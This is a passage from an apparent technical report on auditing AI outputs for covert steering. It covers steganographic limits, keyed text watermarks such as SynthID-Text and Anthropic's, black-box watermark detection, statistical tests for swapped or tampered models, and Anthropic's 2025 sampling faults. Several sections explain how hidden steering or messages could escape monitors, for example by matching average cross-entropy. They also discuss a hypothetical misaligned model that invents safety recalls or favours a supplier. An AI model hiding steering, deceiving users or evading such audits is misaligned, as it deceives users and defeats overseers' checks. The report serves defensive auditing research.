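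In *Provably Secure Steganography*, Hopper, von Ahn and Langford (2009) proved a tighter limit for systems that must work on any source of text and can learn about it only by sampling. In each block of text, such a system can safely hide no more bits than the block's min-entropy, which is −log₂ of the probability of the most likely outcome. The three-word draw at temperature 1 has a min-entropy of 0.97 bits, compared with a Shannon entropy of 1.29 bits. The number of samples also limits how much the system can hide. With t samples per block, it can hide about log₂ t bits, so hiding 20 bits in one block would take about a million samples.

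### Selection with a secret key

Hiding a message while matching a distribution perfectly requires fresh secret randomness, and the amount required grows with the amount hidden. A short, reused key isn't enough, because an investigator with unlimited computing power could in principle try every possible key until one explained the record. Cryptographers therefore settle for a weaker guarantee called computational indistinguishability, which means that no test that finishes in a reasonable time has more than a negligible advantage in telling output with a hidden message from ordinary output.

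Hopper and colleagues showed that hiding with this guarantee is possible if and only if one-way functions exist and the sender can sample from the honest distribution. One-way functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most cryptographers believe they exist, and much of modern cryptography depends on it. The guarantee holds even if the investigator knows the honest distribution and the hiding method and chooses the hidden messages, as long as the key stays secret.

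The proofs also assume that the sender can draw perfect, independent samples and can go back and draw again from the same point. Hopper and colleagues caution that this assumption would fail if the source were a person, because a person can't give independent answers to the same prompt. A language model on a server comes much closer to meeting it.

Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2024), in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, proved a related result for generated text. If one-way functions exist, a secret key can guide the choice of tokens so that nobody without the key can feasibly distinguish the output from the model's ordinary output. This holds even if users choose their own prompts and adapt them to earlier replies. Watermarks are a working example of this keyed selection and let a key holder recognise a model's text. *SoK* (2024), a survey of watermarking, notes that the guarantee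 can only be computational, since undetectability against unlimited computing power is impossible.

The survey also notes that an undetectable watermark can't lower the quality of the text by any measure that a computer can efficiently calculate, because that measure would then serve as a detector. The same reasoning limits how much steering a key can hide. Counting how often a system names Alder is an efficient calculation, so if a key made the system name Alder noticeably more often, the count would expose it. Keyed selection can hide a pattern that only the key reveals, but it can't hide a large change in something that investigators already measure.

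It also requires control over which tokens are output. The provider or an intruder on the server has that control, but an ordinary misaligned model does not. The theorems cover only investigators who can query the system and read its outputs but don't have the logged probabilities or the sampling seeds.

### Acts too rare to appear in tests

An invented safety recall differs from a tilt because an honest assistant should almost never produce one. A single clear case is then strong evidence, and the difficulty lies in seeing one at all. If each answer has a small probability r of containing an invented recall, the chance that n independent answers contain none is (1 − r)ⁿ, or roughly exp(−rn). Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

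exp(−rn) = 0.05, so r = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

A developer who finds no invented recalls in 10,000 test answers can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000, a result statisticians call the rule of three. Over 100 million uses, that leaves room for anywhere from zero to about 30,000 invented recalls. To bring the limit down to one expected recall in 100 million uses, the developer would need 300 million tests without an invented recall, three times as many answers as the assistant would give in use. Researchers can sometimes avoid this problem by estimating rare behaviour from the model's probabilities instead of waiting for it to happen.

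The number of tests needed grows as 1/r here, much more slowly than the 1/δ² for a tilt. If an assistant invents a recall in 1 of every 1,000 answers, about 3,000 answers give a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Detecting a tilt of the same size, from 50% to 50.1%, takes more than 3 million choices. Much of this advantage disappears if honest systems also make the error. If an honest assistant accidentally invents a recall once in every 2,000 answers, showing that another assistant invents one in every 1,000 would take nearly 40,000 answers, at a 1% false-alarm rate and 90% power.

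The rule also assumes that the tests resemble real use. If a model invents recalls only for buyers who are about to sign a large contract, and no test includes such a buyer, a clean record puts no upper limit on how often the model invents recalls for them.

### Where the assumptions fail

Real choices are often not independent. Suppose orders arrive in batches of ten and the assistant names the same supplier throughout each batch. The 1,300 orders then contain only 130 independent choices, and an honest assistant would have a more than 20% chance of setting off the alarm at 692, instead of 1%. The investigator would need about 13,000 orders to get the intended error rates. Pradhan and colleagues allowed for this kind of dependence by grouping the replies to each question when they calculated the uncertainty in their results.

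The square-root law can still hold when the items in a record depend on one another. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (Filler, Ker and Fridrich, 2009) proved it for material in which each item depends on the one before, though the proof assumed that the hidden changes were independent of one another. This kind of dependence changes the amount of data needed, but the amount of influence that can stay hidden still grows with the square root of the record's length.

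Unequal stakes are a more serious problem, because the law applies to the number of orders, not their value. If one contract is worth as much as all the others together, steering that contract alone may be enough. Suppose an honest system would choose Alder with probability 0.5. A test with a 1% false-alarm rate couldn't flag a system that always gave Alder the largest contracts until it had done so seven times in a row, since six in a row would happen by chance about once in 64 tries. Testing large contracts separately is still worthwhile, because a handful of them would barely affect the overall count, but a firm might not sign seven in the lifetime of a model. The fact that hidden influence shrinks as a share of all choices therefore offers little reassurance about such decisions.

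The calculations also depend on knowing the reference distribution. Suppose an honest assistant would name Alder 52% of the time because of some harmless difference in the catalogue, but the investigator assumes 50%. A test on 1,300 orders would have about a 19% chance of wrongly flagging the assistant, and a test on 32,500 orders would almost always do so. A longer record reduces the error due to chance but doesn't correct a mistaken baseline, so no amount of data can reliably reveal a tilt smaller than the uncertainty about how often an honest assistant would name Alder.

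This problem is manageable when the sampler is dishonest, because the investigator can use the untampered model's own probabilities as the reference. If the model is misaligned, those probabilities are themselves suspect, and the investigator needs to compare its replies with what a well-intentioned model would have said, which nobody can compute directly. Pradhan and colleagues partly got around this by comparing replies to users with opposite leanings, but the comparison did not show how much criticism an honest adviser would have offered.

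## Text watermarks as steered sampling in everyday use

Some AI companies already steer sampling openly and for a benign purpose, which is to watermark their models' text. They use a secret key to leave a statistical pattern in the choice of words. Readers can't see the pattern, but a company with the key can test for it to check whether its model probably wrote a passage. The company's sampler adds the pattern after the model has computed its probabilities, so watermarks show what someone in control of a server can do, but don't show what a misaligned model could do on its own.

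### How SynthID-Text picks a word

Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, introduced SynthID-Text, the method that Google uses in its Gemini chatbot. It leaves the model alone and replaces only the final draw. For each new token, the sampler goes through four steps:

1. It scrambles the secret key together with the last four tokens to get a seed.
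2. From the seed, it computes a series of scores for each possible token. Every score is 0 or 1, and without the key the scores look like coin tosses.
3. It draws a group of candidates from the model's probabilities in the usual random way, so a likely token can appear several times.
4. It pairs the candidates off in a knockout tournament. The higher first score wins in round one, the higher second score in round two, and so on, and a random pick settles ties. The winner of the final becomes the next token.

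Suppose the text so far is "The weather today was cold and", with the same three candidate words and temperature-1 probabilities as before. The scores below are invented.

| Word | Model's probability | Score in round 1 | Score in round 2 | Score in round 3 | Chance of winning the tournament |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| overcast | 0.51 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.26 |
| grey | 0.42 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.70 |
| sugary | 0.07 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.04 |

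Three rounds need eight candidates. Suppose the sampler draws "overcast" four times, "grey" three times and "sugary" once. In round one, "grey" beats "overcast" in two matches and "sugary" in a third, and the fourth match is between two copies of "overcast". That leaves three copies of "grey" and one of "overcast". In round two, "overcast" beats one "grey", and the other two copies of "grey" meet each other. "Grey" then beats "overcast" in the final.

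The last column follows from a rule. If S is the total probability of the words that score 1 in a round, the round multiplies the probability of each of those words by 2 − S and the probability of every other word by 1 − S. Dathathri and colleagues usually used thirty rounds in their experiments. That would require drawing about a billion candidates, but the rule gives the same final probabilities without drawing any.

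The key makes "grey" more likely here, but different preceding words produce new scores, which may make "overcast" more likely instead. Averaged over all possible scores, the multiplier is exactly 1, so each word keeps its original probability. Dathathri and colleagues call this non-distortion. They also offer a stronger version with more than two candidates per match, which is easier to detect but lowers the quality of the text.

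If the same four tokens recur within a response, the sampler chooses the next token without the watermark's bias. Applying the same bias at every repetition could trap the text in a loop.

### Testing for the pattern with the key

Anyone with the key can check a text for the watermark without access to the model. They recompute the scores of every token and take the average. Without the watermark, each score is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the average is close to 0.5. The average is higher in watermarked text because high-scoring tokens won more of their matches.

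With thirty rounds, a 200-token text has 6,000 scores. Ordinary text would contain 3,000 ones on average, with a standard deviation of about 39. A text with 3,120 ones, or 52%, is 3.1 standard deviations above the average, and about one in 1,000 ordinary texts would score that high by chance. *TextSeal* (2026), which presents another watermark, uses a test of this kind for SynthID-Text instead of SynthID-Text's own trained detector. It gives legal use as a reason for controlling the false-alarm rate, since a false alarm can amount to a wrongful accusation.

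The key can influence a match only if the two candidates are different words. If they are copies of the same word, the winner's score averages 0.5. If they differ, the winner has the better of two coin tosses, which averages 0.75. The sampler draws the same word twice with probability Σᵢ p(i)², so the average score of a first-round winner is

0.5 + (1 − Σᵢ p(i)²) / 4

This comes to 0.64 for the three-word draw at temperature 1, 0.60 at temperature 0.2, and only 0.505 for a word to which the model gives 99% probability. Detecting this lean takes the same calculation as detecting a tilt towards Alder. A key holder using only the first-round scores would need roughly 170 tokens as uncertain as the weather word, or about 130,000 tokens with 99% probability, for a 90% chance of detection at a 1% false-alarm rate. Using more rounds reduces both numbers, though Dathathri and colleagues note that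 each round leaves less entropy for the next.

Other designs face a similar limit. Su, Wang and Zhao (2026) proved in *Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes* that if a watermark preserves the model's probabilities on average, the relative entropy between marked and unmarked text, as seen by someone with the key, equals the entropy of the model's next-token distribution. No test can gain more evidence per token than this on average, though a better watermark can use more of the available entropy.

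Su and colleagues mainly study sequential detection, where the key holder checks a text while it is still arriving. They mention AI agents as a case where waiting for the end would be a problem. Repeating an ordinary test after every token raises the false-alarm rate, because each test is another chance for a false alarm. Su and colleagues instead keep a running score that starts at 1, and each token multiplies it by a factor that averages no more than 1 if there is no watermark. The score of an unmarked text then has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, however long the text is and however often the key holder checks. The key holder can therefore raise the alarm as soon as a text's score reaches 100.

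Reaching a factor of 100 takes 6.6 bits of evidence (log₂ 100). On average, a story with 1.1 bits of entropy per token could provide that in about six tokens, while the graphics-processor code, with under 0.2 bits per token, would need at least 33. Real detectors need more tokens because calculating the best possible factor requires the model's probabilities, which the tester usually doesn't have.

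### Anthropic's watermark

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable way, as *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) explains. Anthropic signed the accompanying code of practice in July and announced on 14 August that future Claude models would use a version of SynthID-Text. The company applies the watermark worldwide because it had no durable way to limit watermarking to Europe.

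Anthropic compared the method to a game of Monopoly in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. The moves are just as unpredictable to the players, but anyone who has a record of the game and knows pi can check where they came from. The watermark contains no information about the user or the conversation.

New models carry the watermark from launch, and Anthropic has been adding it to older ones. On 3 November it announced the watermark for Claude Mythos 5, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* currently lists 19 models, from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2, which came out on 9 November. For six of the older models, the watermark may be missing if a developer changes the temperature, top-k or top-p setting. Some newer models no longer accept such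 changes. The detector is in private preview, open to regulators, journalists, researchers and some other organisations.

Anthropic says the watermark is weaker in factual text, exact code and short passages. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the only correct continuation is "Mathematica". Nearly every candidate in a tournament would be that word, so the key would have almost no effect on the output. Most code leaves similarly little choice. If a user asks Claude only to correct the grammar of their own text, only the corrections can carry the watermark.

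Short passages have a different problem, which is that they contain too few scores. A 20-token text with thirty rounds has 600 scores, so 52% ones would be 312. Unmarked text would have at least that many ones about one time in six.

### Effects on quality

Anthropic's announcement met with public distrust. According to *Watermarks Without Verification*, the most prominent complaint was that watermarking would inevitably make generated code worse. Anthropic reports that its internal tests found no effect on content, creativity or readability, but its announcement gives no figures, and the published ones come from Google.

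Dathathri and colleagues sent a random share of Gemini users' queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unmarked one, then compared the ratings for nearly 20 million responses. The thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher with the watermark and the thumbs-down rate was 0.02% lower, differences that chance could easily produce. In a smaller test, Gemma 7B, an open Google model, answered 3,000 questions with and without the watermark, and raters showed no significant preference on grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality. Standard benchmarks also showed no loss of ability, though generation took 0.57% longer with the watermark.

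One drawback was that answers to the same prompt became less varied, because a fixed key makes the same words more likely whenever the same context recurs. No single user would notice this, and it might not affect a thumbs-up rate.

The Gemini trial is strong evidence that users were about as satisfied with watermarked text as with unwatermarked text. It is weaker evidence about whether they would notice steering. If a server moved orders from Birch to Alder, the ratings might not change, because Alder is just as good a supplier.

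### Finding a watermark without the key

Someone without the key can't recompute the scores but can look for side effects. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) presents three tests, each for a different family of watermarks, that need only prompts and text answers.

| How the watermark works | What the test looks for | Queries | Estimated cost |
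|---|---|---|---|
| A key raises the logits of some tokens, depending on the preceding ones | A preference that follows the preceding tokens | 8,000 to 9,000 | $2.43 |
| The sampler reuses a fixed list of random numbers | Repeated answers | 1,000 | $0.28 |
| The sampler stops marking contexts it has already used | Odds that change once a context repeats | 150 | $0.10 |

The most expensive test asks a model to complete a sentence with a random word from a list of four fruits. The sentence begins with a phrase such as "I bought", followed by a digit repeated several times. An unwatermarked model may choose some fruits more often than others, but the digit should hardly affect its choice. A watermarked model might often choose one fruit after a run of 3s and rarely after a run of 7s, whatever the opening phrase. The test combines ten opening phrases with nine digits, samples each combination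 about 100 times, and checks whether the choice of fruit depends on the digit more consistently across phrases than chance would explain.

The test for repeated answers works because a fixed list can produce only a limited number of answers to one prompt. An unmarked model asked 1,000 times to continue "This is the story of" should write 1,000 different 50-token openings. We would expect only about 251 from a list of 256 starting points, and about 791 from a list of 2,048.

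In the main experiments, on three open models, each test was typically positive only when the matching kind of watermark was present. Gloaguen and colleagues tried seven models in all, and the fruit test missed two settings on one of the smaller ones. It also detected SynthID-Text on Gemma 7B, provided the run of digits was exactly as long as the context the watermark used. The tests found no watermark in GPT-4, Claude 3 or Gemini 1.0 Pro, none of which was known to have one.

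*Can Watermarked LLMs be Identified by Users via Crafted Prompts?* (2024) took a related approach, comparing the answers a model gave to similar prompts. The method worked at any temperature and detected every tested watermark that used either the preceding tokens or a fixed list of keys.

*Can Watermarked LLMs be Identified by Users via Crafted Prompts?* proposed a watermark that is harder to identify with these tests, but it is also harder for the key holder to detect reliably. Gloaguen and colleagues found the same trade-off in a prototype they built, inspired by the provably undetectable watermark of Christ and colleagues. They describe the provable scheme itself as not yet practical, mainly because it is slow.

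Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, ran the fruit test on the deployed model Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, after Anthropic had stated that the model was watermarked. None of ten configurations detected a watermark. Experiments on an open model suggested a possible reason. If the sampler treats a phrase in the prompt as already used, it leaves the next word unmarked when the model repeats that phrase, and the test relies on that word. The test also missed weak watermarks. It largely failed to detect a version of SynthID-Text with only one round, even with 1,000 samples for each of the 90 prompts, although ten samples were enough to detect a version with two rounds.

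Desyatirikov then redesigned the test so that the model had to assemble a 40-digit number itself before naming a fruit. Only the last digit differed between contexts. The preferred fruit's share varied with that digit by 57 percentage points on Fable, 7 on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 12 on Claude Sonnet 5. Neither Haiku 4.5 nor Sonnet 5 had a watermark at the time.

The audit's pre-planned verdict was inconclusive, even though the result looked like a detection, because Fable refused 44% of the requests and refused more often for some digits than others. An unmarked open model also showed a 59-point swing on the same test, caused only by its own preferences.

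In November, Anthropic's list included Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, which allowed a stronger comparison. On identical prompts and with no refusals, Sonnet 5's swing had grown from 12 points to 47, and the digits that favoured each fruit closely matched Fable's. Haiku 4.5 barely changed, which remains unexplained. Desyatirikov concludes that a keyed watermark is the most plausible explanation for Fable's pattern, although only Anthropic's detector could confirm that a given response is marked.

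Access to that detector matters for anyone who doesn't want to take the provider's word. In *Rethinking LLM Watermark Detection in Black-Box Settings*, Wang, Ren and colleagues argue that because detection requires a secret key, no one can audit it independently without weakening security or trusting the provider. They propose a system that lets a third party verify a watermark without the key.

### Neutral patterns and steered outcomes

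Readers of watermarked text don't notice the pattern, but the key holder can detect it in a long enough passage. Someone who controls a server can therefore steer word choices across millions of answers without users objecting. Outsiders may be able to discover the steering, but the Claude audit took thousands of queries and still left doubt, even though Anthropic had already announced the watermark.

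A server that favoured Alder would be easier to detect than a SynthID-Text watermark. The scores in SynthID-Text don't depend on a word's meaning, and they change with the preceding tokens, so if they favour Alder after one phrase, they are just as likely to favour Birch after another. Someone steering orders would need to favour the same supplier after every phrase, and a simple count of orders would show that bias.

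However, the watermark is neutral only on average, which could confuse an investigation. Suppose the assistant always writes the same sentence before it names a supplier, and the key happens to give Alder a 1 and Birch a 0 in the first round. That round alone would raise Alder's share from 50% to 75%, above the 60% that made the buyers suspicious, even though nobody chose to favor Alder. Sonnet 5's 47-point swing suggests that effects of this size can occur in a deployed model, at least on prompts designed to reveal them.

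An investigator can separate the two explanations by varying the words just before the supplier's name. A bias toward Alder caused by the watermark should shrink or reverse as the wording changes, while a deliberate preference should persist. If the provider shares the watermark key, the investigator can instead calculate how much the watermark should have shifted each choice and include that shift in the reference distribution.

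## What statistical tests on outputs alone can detect

An outside auditor usually has no record of the seed, so they can't check whether a particular token was the one the sampler should have drawn. They can only check whether a batch of answers is consistent with the advertised system. Gloaguen and colleagues tested for watermarks this way, but each of their tests targeted one known kind of pattern. More general tests compare a service's outputs with those of a trusted copy of the model it is advertised as running, and check for any difference.

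Like replay, these tests can detect a swapped model or a tampered server but not a misaligned model, because the trusted copy used for comparison would have the same bias.

### Comparing two sets of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, describe a test that needs only text. It has four steps:

1. The auditor sends the same prompts to the service and to the trusted copy and collects several answers to each prompt from both.
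2. For every pair of answers to the same prompt, the auditor counts the positions where the two have the same token (or the same character, if the service returns plain text).
3. The auditor averages these counts over pairs from the service, pairs from the copy, and mixed pairs. The test statistic is the first average plus the second, minus twice the third.
4. To see how large a value chance can produce, the auditor repeatedly draws both sets from the trusted copy and recalculates the statistic. An unusually large value for the real service raises the alarm.

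Suppose each answer is one of two words, and the service answers "Alder" 60% of the time while the copy does so 50% of the time. Two answers from the copy match 50% of the time, two from the service match 52% of the time, and one from each match 50% of the time. The statistic therefore averages 0.50 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.02, compared with zero for an honest service.

The main experiments used 25 prompts, each asking a model to continue a snippet of Wikipedia for up to 50 tokens. With an average of 10 answers per prompt from each of the two models being compared and a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median power of 77.4% against watermarked models and quantized models, which store their numbers at lower precision. It had much less power to detect the mildest change, from 32-bit to 16-bit precision.

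The test also detected extra training. Gao and colleagues trained a model further on 1,000 examples of code and then tested it on the Wikipedia prompts. After a single pass through the examples, the test already caught the change more than half the time. Someone who retrained a model to favour Alder might therefore leave traces in text that has nothing to do with suppliers.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints, each serving one of four Llama models from Meta. An endpoint could pass by matching Meta's model at either 32-bit or 16-bit precision, and 11 still failed. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The outputs of one provider's version of a small Llama model differed from those of Meta's original about as much as the outputs of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model, did.

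A failed test doesn't show what caused the difference, and the cause can be trivial. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran Gao and colleagues' test on one provider's Mistral model in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, and it flagged a difference in every trial. The provider's system was leaving out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. After they restored the space, the test flagged a difference in 21% of trials.

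The test can also miss differences because it compares one position at a time. Suppose an honest system answers "Alder" or "Birch" and then "now" or "later", choosing each word by a separate fair coin toss. A second system answers only "Alder now" or "Birch later", equally often. In each position, each word is as common in one system's answers as in the other's, so the statistic is zero on average even though the systems answer differently. Counting only exact matches between whole answers would eventually reveal any difference, but long answers almost never match, so a small sample might contain no matches.

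### Ranking each answer against a trusted copy

In Zhu and colleagues' own test, the auditor sends each prompt to the service only once, but has to generate 100 answers to it with the trusted copy and read the copy's probabilities.

1. For each token in an answer, the auditor looks up its rank in the copy's list of possible next tokens, with the most probable first. In the weather example, "overcast" has rank 1, "grey" rank 2 and "sugary" rank 3.
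2. The answer's score is the average of the natural logarithms of these ranks. An answer made up entirely of top-ranked tokens scores 0.
3. The auditor finds where the service's answer falls among the copy's 100 answers. If 30 of them have lower scores, its percentile is 0.30. A random number settles ties.
4. The auditor repeats this for 100 prompts. If the service runs the claimed model, the percentiles should be spread evenly between 0 and 1.

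The Cramér–von Mises test measures how uneven they are:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σᵢ ( (2i − 1)/(2n) − r(i) )²

Here n is the number of prompts and r(i) is the i-th smallest percentile. The fraction (2i − 1)/(2n) is where that percentile would fall if the percentiles were evenly spaced, so a large ω² means the service's answers are too predictable, too surprising or otherwise unlike the copy's.

Zhu and colleagues simulated a dishonest provider that sends only some requests to a different model. They summarised each result as the test's power averaged over every share of diverted requests, from none to all. An honest service would score about 0.05 because of false alarms.

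The test scored between 0.86 and 0.90 when the provider had added hidden instructions to make the model ignore its safety training, and between 0.39 and 0.64 for models quantized to 4 bits. It scored only 0.05 for 8-bit versions of two of the three models, so it flagged them no more often than it would falsely flag an honest service.

The prompts came from real conversations with a chatbot. This matters because a dishonest provider that recognised an audit could answer it honestly and keep cheating everyone else. Zhu and colleagues haven't tested their method against a provider that knows exactly how it works.

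### Average cross-entropy

Karvonen and colleagues used a simpler test as a baseline for their seed-based method. The auditor runs the served text through the trusted copy, reads the probability p that the copy gave each token, and averages −log₂ p over all the tokens to get the cross-entropy. The auditor doesn't need to generate answers for comparison, but does need to know what cross-entropy an honest system would produce on similar prompts, since entropy varies with the task.

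When tokens are drawn honestly from the copy's distribution, their expected cross-entropy equals that distribution's entropy. In the weather example at temperature 1, "overcast" contributes 0.97 bits, "grey" 1.26 and "sugary" 3.85, and the average over many honest draws is 1.29 bits.

In tests by Karvonen and colleagues, the cross-entropy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, averaged about 0.72 bits per token when the model ran correctly, 0.81 with 4-bit quantization, and 0.89 when the temperature was 1.1 instead of 1.0. Single tokens vary much more than these averages do, with a standard deviation of about 1.3 bits. If tokens were independent, an auditor would need roughly 3,000 of them to detect the quantization with 90% power and a 1% false-alarm rate, and fewer than 1,000 to detect the temperature change. For some faults, including quantization, Karvonen and colleagues found that a cross-entropy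 test needs about 5 to 10 times as many samples as a check that uses the seed.

They then adjusted the quantized systems to bring their average cross-entropy close to the honest value. Detection fell almost to chance, although the systems were still quantized.

For the 4-bit version of Llama, the published average is 0.66 bits, slightly below the honest average of 0.72, and the detector flagged only averages above the honest one. A detector that also flagged low averages might have caught this system with enough text. Detection would have been harder with another model, Qwen3-8B, where the averages were closer, at 0.53 and 0.55.

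### Why one number can miss steering

Very different systems can have the same average cross-entropy. For example, a faulty sampler might draw "overcast" 89% of the time, "sugary" 11% of the time and "grey" never. Its average cross-entropy under the original model is 1.29 bits, the same as for honest sampling, but anyone counting the words would notice the fault almost immediately.

Any single summary statistic gives many different outputs the same value, so it can't detect a shift from one of those outputs to another. Cross-entropy, for example, gives equally probable tokens the same score. If the model assigns 50% each to Alder and another name, either choice contributes exactly one bit, so cross-entropy can't detect a server that favours Alder.

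The table shows what each test would measure, on average, if the answers were single words and the two suppliers had almost equal probabilities.

| Measurement | Honest server | Server naming Alder 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers naming Alder | 50% | 60% |
| Gao and colleagues' statistic | 0 | 0.02 |
| Percentiles below 0.5 in the rank test, if the copy always ranks Alder first | 50% | 60% |
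| Percentiles below 0.5 in the rank test, if the copy ranks Alder first for half of the prompts | 50% | 50% |
| Average cross-entropy | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The rank test can miss the tilt toward Alder because it measures how highly the copy ranks an answer, not which supplier the answer names. If Alder is the copy's first choice for some prompts and its second for others, the extra high-ranked answers in the first group cancel the extra low-ranked answers in the second.

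Gao and colleagues' statistic is sensitive to the 60% tilt, but it squares the difference for each prompt and so discards its direction. By a rough calculation, with 25 prompts, 10 answers per prompt from each side and a 5% false-alarm rate, it would detect the tilt about one time in six. Comparing the total number of Alders in the same two sets of answers would detect it about seven times in ten, because small leans in the same direction add up across prompts.

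An auditor who already suspects a particular kind of steering should count how often the suspected outcome occurs. *AgentProv* (2026) comes close to this by testing which tool an AI agent chooses. It treats two answers as matching only if they come from the same prompt template and name the same option. With enough samples, the test can detect any difference in how often the agent chooses each tool, but only for choices the auditor thought to test.

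Karvonen and colleagues recommend running several detectors in parallel, each suited to a different kind of failure. This leaves fewer ways for a changed system to look normal, but the auditor must set stricter thresholds to keep the overall false-alarm rate down.

### When honest services differ

Honest providers of the same model choose their own temperature, filters and background instructions, often without documenting them, and each choice changes the text. An auditor who compares every service with one reference setting will accuse some honest providers.

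*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, measured how much avoiding these accusations reduces the ability to detect substitutions. The researchers adapted Gao and colleagues' test and the rank test, setting the thresholds so that a range of legitimate configurations would pass. They simulated a provider that answered 10% of 200 requests with a cheaper model. In the main experiments, neither test detected the substitution on short answers.

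The company's own test first looks for a single temperature at which the whole batch seems typical of the claimed model. This accounts for much of the effect of honest settings. The test then counts the answers that are still far too surprising. With 200 requests, it detected 10% substitution 33% to 100% of the time for the main substitutes, with a false-alarm rate of at most 6.9% on any of 26 honest endpoints. However, it never detected one version of the claimed model's previous release when the requests used ordinary user settings.

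This approach works well for detecting a provider that occasionally swaps in another model, because some of the substitute's answers will look unusual for the claimed model. Steered recommendations may not stand out this way, since both "Alder" and "Birch" were likely answers from the claimed model anyway.

### Anthropic's faults of August and September 2025

The faults in Anthropic's deployed systems in 2025 give some idea of how long it takes to notice such a problem. Two affected the choice of tokens, and a third sent requests to the wrong servers.

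| Fault | Began | Claude models | Fix or rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare tokens received high probabilities | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 2 September |
| The sampler sometimes dropped the most likely token | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, and possibly some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 traffic | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | from 4 September |

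A misconfigured server caused the first token fault, which could put Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of an English answer, or an obvious syntax error in code. The fault affected the two Opus models only until 28 August.

The second goes back to December 2024, when Anthropic found that its system sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. Parts of the calculation ran at different numerical precisions and ranked different tokens first. Engineers added a workaround. In August 2025, they rewrote the code to remove the underlying cause and took out the workaround, not knowing that it had also been hiding a separate fault in the fast, approximate search for the top tokens.

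That fault appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. It also depended on which operations had run before it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Engineers could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4, but they reversed the change there as a precaution.

Anthropic published traffic figures only for the routing fault, not for the token faults. The routing fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August, after a routine load-balancing change. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server during the episode.

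Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. These first complaints can't have been about the token faults, which began almost three weeks later. By the end of the month, three faults were producing different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, so the reports didn't point to a single cause. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the company did not immediately connect the increase to that day's load-balancing change.

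Anthropic's evaluations also missed the problem. The company says it relied too heavily on noisy tests, and that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a bad token need not spoil the final answer. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the affected conversations.

Afterwards, Anthropic switched to an exact search for the top tokens, ran more of the calculation at higher precision, and added a check for unexpected characters before new code goes live. It also promised more sensitive evaluations, including some that run continuously on the live system.

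Similar problems recurred in spring 2026, this time without a sampling fault. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the complaints to three product changes: a lower default for how long the model reasons, a bug that deleted its earlier reasoning, and an instruction to be brief. The early complaints again looked like normal variation, and internal evaluations didn't reproduce the problems at first. The brevity instruction had passed several weeks of testing before a broader set of evaluations found a 3% drop on one test.

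### How far this applies to deliberate steering

In 2025, Anthropic took between one and three weeks to find and reverse the token faults, and about a month to start fixing the routing fault. Nobody was trying to hide these faults, and some of the errors were obvious to any reader. A company would probably take longer to notice a server that covertly favoured Alder, because users would have no bad answers to report.

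But the token faults were hard to detect partly because they were erratic. Steering usually has to be fairly consistent to achieve much, so a simple count can reveal it if somebody thinks to count. Anthropic was also relying mainly on benchmarks and complaints about quality, which are poor ways to detect a small change in how a system chooses tokens.

Comparing the served text directly with the model's probabilities might have found the token faults sooner, because both faults replaced likely tokens with less likely ones, which raises the average cross-entropy. In Karvonen and colleagues' simulations, cross-entropy detected a sampler that, at only 1% of positions, ignored the model's probabilities and picked evenly between the two most likely tokens. Cross-entropy would still miss swaps between equally likely suppliers.

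The episode is less informative about a misaligned model. Anthropic could recognise these faults because it knew what its software was supposed to do, and could fix them by restoring the earlier code. If the model itself favoured Alder, there might be no correct version to restore. An auditor could compare it with an earlier model, but almost any retraining changes the text enough to trigger a sensitive test, so a positive result would be only weak evidence that the new model was steering.

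## Fixed seeds and reproducible inference

An auditor who has the seed can in principle catch a tampered server from a single changed answer. In practice, the same prompt and seed often produce different text even on a server that hasn't been tampered with, because the logits change slightly between runs.

### Why the same seed can give different text

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the result of a sum can depend on its order. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. Adding them from left to right gives 1,000, because 1,004 rounds to 1,000 each time. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

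The order in which a model adds numbers depends on how busy the server is. Servers process many users' requests together in a batch, using routines called kernels that run on graphics processors (GPUs). *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a GPU with two processing units that must add four numbers, a, b, c and d, for each request. With one request, the units share the work and compute (a + b) + (c + d). With four requests, each unit handles whole requests and adds each request's numbers one after another. Users can't see who else is using the server, so the resulting change in rounding looks random to them.

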